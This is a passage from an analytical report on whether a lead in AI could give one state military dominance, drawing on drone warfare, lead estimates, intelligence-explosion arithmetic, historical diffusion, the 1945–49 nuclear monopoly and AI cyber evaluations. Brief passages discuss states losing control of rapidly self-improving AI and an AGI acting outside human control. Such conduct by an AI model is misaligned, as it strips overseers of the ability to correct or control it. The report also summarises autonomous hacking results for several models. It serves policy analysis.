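| Turkey | Presidency of Defence Industries | Kızılelma and other uncrewed aircraft | No separate public total | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Advanced Technology Research Council | Falcon | No separate public total | No; a state institute trains smaller models |

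The budget figures cover different kinds of spending, so they cannot be used to rank the programmes. South Korea's, for example, is for civilian models, and Japan's is mostly for vehicles.

### What combat has shown so far

Ukraine's continued purchases of AI guidance modules are the best evidence that they work, stronger than any published hit rate. An army short of money has little reason to keep buying modules that make no difference, and its crews find out within days whether a drone still hits when the signal drops. But the purchases don't show how large the effect is. To measure it, an army would have to fit modules to a random half of its drones, send all of the drones against similar targets under similar jamming, and compare the hits. No army is known to have published such a test.

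There is also good evidence that AI speeds up the search for targets. The Israeli army and its critics, who agree on little else, both say that AI helped the army find targets much faster than before. Independent evidence about accuracy is scarce. UN satellite analysis cited by Ben Daniel found that about 78% of Gaza's buildings had been damaged or destroyed by July 2025, but satellite images cannot show whether software selected a building or whether the people inside were militants.

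Nearly all the other figures come from people with something to sell or defend. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*, published by Ukraine's state fundraising platform, advertises software that detects Russian equipment in 2.2 seconds, but that figure has little military meaning without an error rate. Other armies are doing little to fill the gap in evidence, and the Australian Army Research Centre describes their efforts to learn from Ukraine's drone war as "unstructured and fragmented".

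The officers who described Lavender were users too, but they had less reason to flatter it. Several admitted to conduct they could be prosecuted for, and one defended the system while conceding its faults. Their anonymity makes their claims hard to check, but their account is the most detailed public evidence of how soldiers treat an AI system's recommendations under pressure. It suggests that a promise of human review means little unless the reviewers have enough time to disagree with the system.

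## How long a lead in AI would last

The AI that armed forces use today has sped up wars but has not decided them. Some officials and researchers believe that the first state to reach AGI or superintelligence would dominate the others. They have much more capable systems in mind than today's, and their claim depends partly on how far ahead that state would be, and for how long.

### Leads and dominance

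A lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. If Chinese companies needed six months to match today's best American model, the American lead would be six months.

A first-mover advantage is a benefit of reaching a capability before rivals do, however small or brief. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, gives a modest example. The best hacking models are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private. Defenders who can use them therefore have a few months to repair software before anyone can download an open model with the same skills.

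A decisive strategic advantage is far larger than a lead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who set out the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), meant a superiority large enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". People arguing about AI policy often move from a lead to dominance without saying so. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, as saying the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts". It doesn't follow that a few more months would let either country rule the other, though every month may well count for sales or cyber defence.

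### The argument for dominance

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list four assumptions behind calls for a race: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it brings a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that rivals are racing or soon will. The assumption about decisive advantage needs an argument of its own, which runs roughly as follows:

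1. One state gets ahead in AI.
2. Its AI speeds up the development of better AI, so the lead grows.
3. Rivals cannot copy or steal what the leader has built.
4. The leader can turn superior AI into power over other states.

The last step depends on weapons, factories and nuclear deterrence as well as on AI, so it could fail even if all the earlier steps were true.

The argument works only if all four steps hold. If each has a 70% chance and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 24%. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) treat keeping a lead, stopping the spread of the technology and converting capability into a decisive advantage as separate challenges for an American national project, and think some look very difficult. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to frontier AI, so they are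 not neutral about such a project. Multiplying the probabilities may also be too pessimistic, because the steps support one another. For example, if AI improved itself very quickly, a stolen model would soon be out of date, so theft would do less to close the gap.

### What a lead is worth

A lead of six months matters more when progress is fast. Suppose AI capability doubles every D months and the leader is L months ahead. The leader is then 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower. If D is 4, a lead of 4 months makes the leader twice as capable, and a lead of 12 months makes it eight times as capable.

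Estimating how long a lead would last requires a measure of AI capability. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures it by how long the tasks a model can do would take a skilled person. A model has a time horizon of two hours if it succeeds at half of the tasks that take a person two hours. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. AISI and Anthropic later estimated a doubling time of around four months. The current rate is hard to measure because METR considers its tasks unreliable for horizons above 16 hours, which the best models had reached by May 2026.

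The table gives the leader's multiple for doubling times and leads in the range of these and other current estimates.

| Doubling time | Lead of 4 months | Lead of 7 months | Lead of 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 | 5.0 | 20 |
| 4 months | 2.0 | 3.4 | 9.5 |
| 7 months | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.6 |

A model that can handle a two-day task instead of a one-day task is twice as capable by METR's measure, but that doesn't make its owner twice as powerful. The time it takes for the length of tasks models can handle to double also differs between skills. For hacking, Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder. Lyptus also found that open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones, so by this measure closed models could do hacking tasks about twice as long as open ones could.

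Lyptus also found that performance depends heavily on how much computing power a model uses per task. When GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model, could process ten million tokens (short pieces of text) per task instead of two million, its time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At Lyptus' doubling time, that gain equals about ten months of progress, more than the open models' entire lag. A follower could therefore make up much of its disadvantage on a few important tasks by using more computing power on each, but a leader with more chips could use that much on many more tasks.

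The lead grows if AI makes the leader progress s times as fast while the follower continues at its old pace. In t months, the leader makes st months' worth of progress at the old pace and the follower makes t months' worth, so a lead of L months becomes L + (s − 1)t. If s is 2, a lead of 4 months grows to 16 months after a year. If capability doubles every 4 months at the old pace, the leader goes from being twice as capable as the follower to 16 times as capable.

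The assumption most likely to fail is that the follower never speeds up. Suppose it gets the same boost as soon as its own AI reaches the level at which the leader's boost began. It reaches that level four months after the leader and then follows the same path, so it stays four months behind, while the leader's multiple rises from 2 to 4 and stays there. To keep widening its lead, the leader needs a boost that the follower cannot reproduce, such as far more chips on which to run AI researchers.

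The value of s is also unlikely to stay constant. It could rise as the AI researchers improve, or fall as they run out of easy discoveries. If the follower can copy the leader's work, the formula overstates the lead from the start.

### How far behind the followers are

The United States leads China in AI, by four to nine months on most estimates. Much of the evidence compares open models with closed ones, which is a reasonable guide to the gap between the two countries because the strongest open models are now mostly Chinese and the strongest closed ones American.

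Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch compared the best open model available with earlier closed models to find the most recent date when the best closed model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months. This standard is lenient because an open model can meet it while probably still being somewhat weaker. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag rose to six months.

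Government testers have compared individual models. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers a model released in June by Z.ai, a Beijing company. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists the group's findings by date, includes a more recent hacking comparison.

| Source | What it compared with the best closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
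| Epoch AI | Open models, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| AISI | Open models on hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months (6 to 10 for most of 2025) |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 on hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

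The true lead is probably longer than the overall figures suggest. Developers of open models seem to tune them more heavily for public tests, and *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the online forum LessWrong, found that these tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Leading American companies also use their best models internally before releasing them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from an average Chinese lag of about seven months and adds the author's own estimate of two months for this delay.

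Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, shows why a single ranking is a poor guide to the size of a lead. It scored above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, responded with a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But when UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly assessed the model's hacking ability, they found it well behind the strongest American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models. In another test, the American models gained the ability to run any code on the target in an average of 20 of 41 cases, compared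 with none for Kimi K3.

Both results can be right, since a model may nearly match its rivals on common tasks and fail at the hardest ones. The hardest tasks matter more to an argument about dominance. Yet Kimi K3 could already complete the whole network attack, though it succeeded in only one of ten attempts, while the best American models succeeded in six or seven out of ten.

These measurements support the first step of the argument, that one state can get ahead, more strongly than the idea that a lead grows by itself. Open models were about three months behind on average between 2023 and late 2025 and about four months behind in early 2026, while AI improved greatly. American companies' better resources may have widened the gap over that period while Chinese companies' copying narrowed it, with both effects large and roughly equal. In that case, the lead could grow quickly if the copying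 stopped.

### Does AI speed up its own development?

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that runaway progress will probably follow once AI systems are as good as people at AI research, and that it has arguably begun. Each generation of AI would help build a better one in less time, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion. Even a short lead would then be valuable, because the state that started the process first could be several generations ahead before its rivals began.

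The most direct public evidence comes from Anthropic, an AI developer. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the exact share is somewhat uncertain. Despite this increase, the company has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

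The two findings are consistent. Suppose the work Claude led took no time and people did the remaining 74% at their old speed. If the tasks had to be done one after another, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, AI would have to remove half of the time. AI also helps with work it does not lead, which would raise the figure, but researchers still have to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips, which would lower it. At 1.35 times the old pace, a 4-month lead would grow to about 8 months in a year if the follower did not speed up.

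The share that Claude leads is rising fast, so the acceleration could become much larger, although each further improvement may be harder to find. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Brundage and Werner's argument that adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns, which makes it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it.

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad, and that this should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the advantage adds only a little over three months. By that reckoning, a state that doubled its advantage again, at huge cost, would extend its lead from 13 months to about 16.

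Better algorithms could get round the limit by getting more out of the same chips. If AI systems doing research kept finding such improvements, the leader could pull away without building more data centres, provided each improvement made the next easier to find; if each made the next harder, the burst of progress would fade. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave this open, and the measurements so far do not settle it, because they come from a period when people still led most of the research.

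### Theft, distillation and published research

A lead will also last only if rivals cannot copy what the leader has built, and at present they have several ways to copy it.

A rival that steals a frontier model's weights catches up in models that same day. Security specialists use a scale on which level 5 means that a company can withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the leading AI companies at about level 2 or 3 and think they are very unlikely to reach level 4 or 5 through a few months of quick fixes. If the stolen model could do AI research, the thief could also use it to speed up its own progress.

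However, a thief with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could run far fewer copies of the stolen model and would need skilled people to improve it. It would also have to steal again when the leader trained the next version. A single theft would therefore interrupt a lead, but the leader could regain it if it still had more chips, better researchers or both.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is slower but requires no break-in. IFP estimates that it closes about 6.5 months of the 13-month lead that American compute should provide. If capability doubles every four months, that would reduce the American advantage from a factor of about 9.5 to about 3. The estimate rests on scarce evidence, including DeepSeek's own experiments with distillation, so it suggests that the effect is large but does not reliably measure it. According to ChinaTalk, copying in a broader sense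 is worth somewhat more, because Chinese developers can also read published research, hear about promising methods, and buy training data and practice tasks for a fraction of the original price once they are no longer new.

To defend against distillation, American companies now hide the full reasoning that a model writes before it answers, because that text is especially useful for training another model. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to less than 1%. If results like these held up against determined attackers, distillation would become a much weaker way to catch up.

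But a company cannot hide everything its AI does and still sell the product. A programmer who uses an AI agent has to see which files it edits and which tests it runs. A rival developer can record those actions, run the resulting code to check it, and train its own model on whatever works. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round its safeguards. In September it accused Alibaba of a campaign of 151 million exchanges with its models, aimed at software engineering and other long tasks. Those skills matter most for speeding up AI research, because most of that research is software work.

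Limits on chips could matter as much as limits on copying. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the US government has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and that Z.ai has allegedly delayed releases as a result. Together with the new defences against distillation, these restrictions could increase the Chinese lag to as much as nine months. Even this forecast lag would be shorter than the 13 months that IFP's compute estimate implies.

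A follower that relies on copying the leader's models cannot use them to overtake the leader, and it can copy only the models it has access to. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers might lose about six months of fresh material to learn from. A leader that kept its best models secret could therefore build a longer lead than today's companies have, provided that nobody stole the weights.

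### Whether any single step is decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that an AI race has a finishing line, meaning a level of AI that gives its first owner dominance over everyone below it. If progress is continuous, each new model is only somewhat better than the last. Dominance could then depend on the size of the gap between states rather than on who reaches a given level first. For illustration, a state with the thirtieth level of AI might be able to dominate a rival still at the fifteenth but not one at the twenty-ninth.

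If each level is one doubling of capability and a doubling takes four months at the old pace, a gap of 15 levels is a lead of 60 months. A leader that starts 4 months ahead and progresses twice as fast as its rival needs 56 months to open that gap, which gives the rival time to respond. A leader that progresses ten times as fast needs about six months.

The obvious reply to the continuity objection is that, in an intelligence explosion, progress could pass through every level in order and still be too fast for the follower to react. This reply works only if the acceleration is very large and the leader can keep it to itself. Anthropic has reported nothing close to a tenfold acceleration, but an intelligence explosion is hard to rule out because it would begin only with systems better than today's.

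For some purposes a follower does not need to catch up. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The model was six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. A lead in AI removes a rival's ability to do harm only if the leader can also build defences that the rival's weaker models cannot breach.

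Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the leading state might lose control of an intelligence explosion. The faster AI improved, the less time people would have to check whether each new system still did what they intended, and a state that lost control of its AI would have no strategic advantage to use. The acceleration most likely to produce a long lead would therefore also make it harder for the leading state to benefit from one, although the risk of losing control does not make a long lead less likely.

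## Whether better AI becomes military power

A state with a long lead in AI and firm control of its systems would still have to turn that lead into power over other states. Supporters of an AI race tend to treat this as the easy part. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the argument, AGI would automate most labour, which would bring massive economic and technological superiority, and then military superiority. In the past, turning economic and technological superiority into military superiority has often taken decades. Very capable AI might shorten that time, but probably more in some kinds of conflict than in others.

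### Inventing a weapon and learning to use it

The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 and gained little from it. It was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, so it valued carriers mainly as bases for planes that spotted targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and saw that a carrier could attack on its own, as a floating airfield.

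In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) applies to AI the adoption-capacity theory he first set out in his 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*. He argues that who gains from a military innovation depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. The cost depends on the price of the hardware and on whether civilian companies make it anyway. The organisational change is greatest when an innovation alters what a force sees as its main job or threatens the status of its leading officers, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

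If an innovation is cheap and easy to absorb, it spreads quickly and the first user gains little. If it is expensive but easy to absorb, rich states gain. Horowitz puts nuclear weapons in this group in his book. An innovation that demands major reorganisation can upset the ranking of states, because the leading armed force has the most to lose from changing. It can also give those who master it a long advantage. The Soviet Union, for example, tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed.

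Horowitz compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which improve many weapons without being weapons themselves. In 2018 he thought the advantage of developing military AI first would depend on how much it drew on commercial technology. If military AI came mostly from commercial products, it would spread fast and armed forces would end up with systems of similar quality, so they would compete on how many they had and how well they used them. If the most important military uses had no civilian counterpart, as might be true of software that coordinates a whole battle, first movers could gain much more.

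So far, events fit the commercial route better. The Pentagon's targeting software runs on models that companies also sell to the public, and PLA units download DeepSeek for free. But having the same model does not make two armies equally good at using it. In 1940, Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, and Germany won the Battle of France because it had worked out how to combine them.

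Horowitz also noticed that the Pentagon could adopt Maven easily because software that searches drone video threatens nobody's career. By contrast, the US Navy passed over a combat drone that could take off and land on carriers by itself, and instead bought an uncrewed tanker to refuel its piloted jets. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is an attempt at this harder kind of change.

His theory is weaker evidence about AGI, because the 2018 article covers only AI built for particular tasks. In a brief aside, he doubts that any country would get far enough ahead in AGI to lock in its advantage before others caught up. Even if a lead lasted, an armed force could be slow to use it.

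### Diffusion over decades

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). General-purpose technologies have uses throughout the economy, and Ding argues that the country that spreads them most widely overtakes the others, even if it did not invent them. Spreading a technology that widely takes decades and depends on training large numbers of ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant scientists. Many other accounts attribute a country's rise to dominance of the newest industries.

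One of Ding's cases is the period from 1870 to 1914. Germany led in chemicals, the most advanced science-based industry of the time, and made almost nine-tenths of the world's synthetic dyes, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding argues that this was because American factories used machine tools much more widely. These tools produce interchangeable parts for goods as different as rifles and bicycles. Technical schools trained mechanical engineers, and standard screw threads helped methods spread from one industry to another. By 1907, American industry was more than twice as machine-intensive as British or German industry. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimates that the US share of world manufacturing rose from about 15% in 1880 to 32% in 1913, while Britain's fell from 23% to 14%.

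Besides diffusion, the causes included an American population that nearly doubled over those years and the country's abundant coal, iron and land. The machinery figure is better evidence for Ding's argument than the manufacturing shares, because a growing population does not by itself make industry more mechanised.

Economic strength also took time to become military strength. The United States had only about 100,000 regular soldiers in 1914. After it entered the First World War in April 1917, it needed about a year to get a large army into battle, and that army depended heavily on French guns and aircraft.

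Over a longer period, however, industrial technology did bring something close to world domination. In 1790, Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing output and China about a third, according to CNAS (2021). By 1900 Europe had 62%, China 6% and India less than 2%, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. They had already held about a third in 1800, before most of Europe industrialised, so industrialisation explains only part of the total. Still, this is the best historical support for the idea that a technological lead can let some states rule others. But it took more than a century, so anyone who expects AI dominance has to show that AI could do the same in years. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) treats this as an open question, since AGI may differ from earlier general-purpose technologies in ways that let a leader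 make its early gains permanent.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread at about the same pace as earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products built on them, and the slower process by which people and organisations change how they work. Factories needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor achieved little until owners redesigned the whole building around it. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a widely used program for detecting sepsis in hospital patients that missed two-thirds of cases.

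"AI as Normal Technology" leaves military AI out of its analysis, partly because much of it is classified. An army in danger of losing a war may accept AI failures that a hospital would not. Ukraine's drone crews adopted AI guidance on a large scale within a few years of the Russian invasion. But a guidance module fits into a drone that crews already know how to fly, so it requires little of the reorganisation that usually slows adoption.

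### Ways round slow institutions

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would compress decades of military progress into a few years. He uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate the advantage this could give a country. The American-led coalition's guided bombs, sensors and early stealth aircraft were perhaps 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's equipment. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

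The Gulf War shows that a large technological lead can be decisive in battle. But American forces had spent more than a decade building their weapons and retraining to use them, so the war doesn't show that such a lead works without slow institutional change. Stephen Biddle, a scholar of military strategy, argued in a 1996 article that the coalition's technology was so devastating because Iraqi troops made basic mistakes, such as digging positions that attackers could easily see. The coalition also chose not to occupy Iraq, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years.

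A better argument for speed is that very capable AI could do the institution's work itself. A state might not need thousands of trained programmers, planners or drone pilots if it could run thousands of copies of a model that already had their skills. How much time this would save depends on how much of the task is physical. AI could design a missile quickly, but the state would still have to test it and build it in large numbers. To direct an army, AI would need weapons that can take its orders and commanders who are willing to let it give orders.

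RAND, an American research organisation, has sorted the ways AGI could affect national security into five "hard problems". Mitre (2025) presented them to a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. The last column of the table shows what each would mean for the leading state.

| Problem | What might happen | Effect on the leading state's power |
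|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | AGI suddenly provides a decisive capability, such as a cyberattack that prevents any cyber retaliation | Large gain, simply from being first |
| Systemic shifts | AGI changes basic conditions of war, such as whether it is easier to hide or to find | Gain only if it adopts AGI better than its rivals |
| Empowered nonexperts | AGI coaches people through making dangerous weapons | Loss, because more people can threaten it |
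| Artificial entities | An AGI acts outside human control | Loss, or no usable gain |
| Instability | Fear of a rival's AGI leads states to arm or attack | Loss, even if AGI would have given nobody an advantage |

Only a wonder weapon would give a state an advantage just for having it first. In systemic shifts, Mitre says, citing Horowitz's book, adopting a technology usually matters more than inventing it. Recent RAND advice to the US military is consistent with this. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) recommends using AI for mass, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command", which means leaving decisions to commanders on the spot. These depend on how an armed force trains, equips and trusts its people, so it cannot get them by buying a better model.

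### Cyber as the nearest test

The most likely wonder weapon is a cyber weapon, because it can be made without a factory. Mitre asks senators to imagine a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million top programmers on demand. Nobody has such a model, but governments and companies have measured how well current models attack computers.

The 32-step network attack in Kimi K3's assessment comes from a range, or simulated company network, that AISI calls "The Last Ones". The attack runs from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished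 it in six of ten. That version also completed a second range, a simulated industrial control system that no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

These networks are easier to attack than real military targets. They have no staff watching for intruders, and the model starts with access to the network and is not penalised for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes that the first version could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself, but says it cannot tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

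Tests on real products are more informative. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found new flaws in a widely used database, a common browser and an up-to-date phone. It solved none of the challenges in the hardest group and did not break into any fully hardened target. In separate tests of evasion, it did about as well as Sol (52% against 51%).

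OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, and on 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, a model is Critical if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. Irregular's results fall short of that. OpenAI may have seen more than Irregular did, because it also relied on its own tests and on expert assessments, or it may have chosen to be cautious.

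Even a model that could break into hardened systems would not necessarily be a decisive weapon. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to disable many systems at about the same time. If there were 20 systems and each attack had an independent 90% chance of working, all 20 attacks would succeed only about 12% of the time. The attacker could improve the odds by getting into the systems months ahead, but it would then have to stay hidden, and evasion is the skill that did not improve. Even if the strike prevented cyber retaliation, the victim would still have its missiles.

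Anthropic did not have this capability to itself for long. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Even Kimi K3, which trails the American models at hacking, finished The Last Ones once, about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

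### Why the same tools help defenders

A model that finds a software flaw can report it to the people who will fix it. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws. The flaws that matter are "zero days", which the attacker knows about but the defender does not.

Suppose a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, and the two search independently. The chance that the defender has found any given flaw is D/N, so the attacker has on average A × (N − D)/N zero days left. The table applies this to a system with ten flaws.

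| Attacker finds | Defender finds | Zero days left, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 6.4 |

When both sides get better at finding flaws together, the attacker gains at first, because it finds more flaws that the defender misses. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, the defender gains, because fewer remain that only the attacker knows. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a simple model of a ground invasion, where an attacker can break through gaps in a small army's line until the defending army is big enough to cover the whole front. They think defence against drone swarms may also follow this pattern, but missile defence probably does not.

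In the last row, the leading state's tools find eight flaws and its rival's defenders find only two. This leaves the leader 6.4 zero days to use, four times as many as when both sides find eight. A lead in AI therefore matters most against a rival that has not yet used good tools on its own systems. If the rival found all ten flaws, the leader would have none to exploit, however much better its AI was.

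The model assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find and that nobody adds new ones. In practice, programmers keep adding flaws as they write new code, some of it with AI, and attackers can exploit a flaw before users install the fix, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. Armed forces are especially exposed because they keep ships and aircraft for decades, along with old software that is hard to update. On the other hand, Garfinkel and Dafoe note that two automated tools may find more of the same flaws than two human teams would, an overlap that helps the defender.

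The leader also faces a choice between attack and defence. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Much of the world runs the same operating systems, browsers and databases, so fixing a flaw to protect an American hospital can also close a way into a Chinese ministry. A government that kept the flaw secret to use against China would leave the hospital exposed to anyone else who found the flaw.

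### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for the four years between the bombing of Hiroshima and the first Soviet test, on 29 August 1949. This is the closest any state has come to sole possession of a decisive weapon. For most of that time, the United States had few bombs. According to declassified government figures, it had 2 in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In early 1947 none was ready for use, and a team of specialists needed about two days to assemble one. Until 1948, the air force had only about 30 aircraft that could carry atomic bombs.

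American leaders hoped the atomic bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, went to a foreign ministers' meeting in London in September 1945 expecting the bomb to strengthen his bargaining position. Vyacheslav Molotov, his Soviet counterpart, joked about it, and the meeting ended without agreement. President Truman later claimed that he had forced Soviet troops out of northern Iran in 1946 with an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one.

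The clearest attempt at nuclear pressure came in 1948, after the Soviet Union blocked the land routes to West Berlin. In July Truman sent about 60 B-29 bombers to Britain. A B-29 had bombed Hiroshima, but these planes lacked the modifications needed to carry atomic bombs. The blockade lasted another ten months, and the Western powers beat it by flying in food and coal. The bomb may have helped by discouraging Stalin from shooting down the transport planes. It did not stop him from tightening his control of Eastern Europe, including through the communist seizure of power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948.

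The American armed forces doubted that atomic bombs could win a war by themselves. In May 1949 a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 of them on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning much of Western Europe. The United States had also cut its own forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to around 1.5 million in 1947, which left it without an army that could occupy the Soviet Union.

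The American nuclear monopoly is strong evidence that a state can be the only one with an extraordinary weapon and still not dominate its main rival. It is weaker evidence about AI. Enriched uranium and plutonium were scarce, so the American stockpile grew slowly, and Truman might have got more from Stalin with 10,000 bombs in 1946 and the means to deliver them. A lead in AI could confer more power than the monopoly did, because a state with enough chips could run thousands of copies of a model as soon as it had trained one. AI may also help to build better AI, whereas having a bomb did not speed up work on the next. But a lead in AI could also confer less power, since today's lead is partial and lasts months, while the nuclear monopoly was total and lasted four years.

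AI might also make threats easier to believe. Stalin could reasonably doubt that Truman would destroy Moscow over access to Berlin, but a state might well be willing to switch off a rival's electricity for a day. It would be hard for the state to prove that it could, because demonstrating a secret way into the power grid would help the rival's engineers find it. The atomic bomb did not have this problem, since everyone knew what it did after Hiroshima and that knowledge gave a city no protection.

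## How rival states would respond

While the United States still had a nuclear monopoly, the Soviet Union ran a crash programme to build its own bomb and stole what it could. Its first bomb was a close copy of the one that destroyed Nagasaki. A state that saw a rival pulling ahead in AI would also respond, and some possible responses would harm the leader more than its lead benefited it.

### The security dilemma

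In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind, even if neither side wants a war. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in a 1978 article that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell each other's offensive weapons from defensive ones. A fortress cannot be used to invade, so building one is unlikely to alarm other states, but a tank can be used for either attack or defence.

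Rival states seem likely to struggle to tell whether an AI programme is meant for attack or defence, because the same model can serve both and a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show what the chips inside are doing. Whether AI makes attack easier than defence is less clear.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. To Beijing, that lead looks much the same whether it is meant for defence or attack. On 16 November 2026, three days before President Trump met President Xi, the Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips rented in other countries. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports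 that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so Bessent's department was restricting China's chips while he led the talks with China on AI risks. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of the chips they could still buy because China was trying to develop its own.

### What a lagging state can do

A state that has fallen behind has six broad options, and it can combine them.

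| Response | What it requires | Main risk to the lagging state |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Chips, researchers and time | It cuts corners on safety and may still lose |
| Steal | Spies or hackers, and chips to run the stolen model | The leader improves its security |
| Sabotage | Access to the leader's computers, staff or suppliers | Retaliation, in return for a short delay |
| Strike | Weapons that can reach the data centres | War, possibly nuclear |
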